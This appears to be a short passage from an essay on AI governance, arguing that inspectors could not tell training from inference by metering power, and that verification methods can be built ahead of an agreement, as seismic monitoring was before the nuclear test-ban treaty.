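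Inspectors for a data center moratorium would gather less useful information. They could record where the buildings are and how much power they draw, but they could not tell from an electricity meter whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers.

Governments can develop better ways to verify a limit before they agree to one. In 1976, an international group of seismologists began designing a system for detecting nuclear tests, twenty years before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was ready to sign. The monitoring network that grew out of this work has detected every nuclear test North Korea has announced, even though the treaty has never entered into force.
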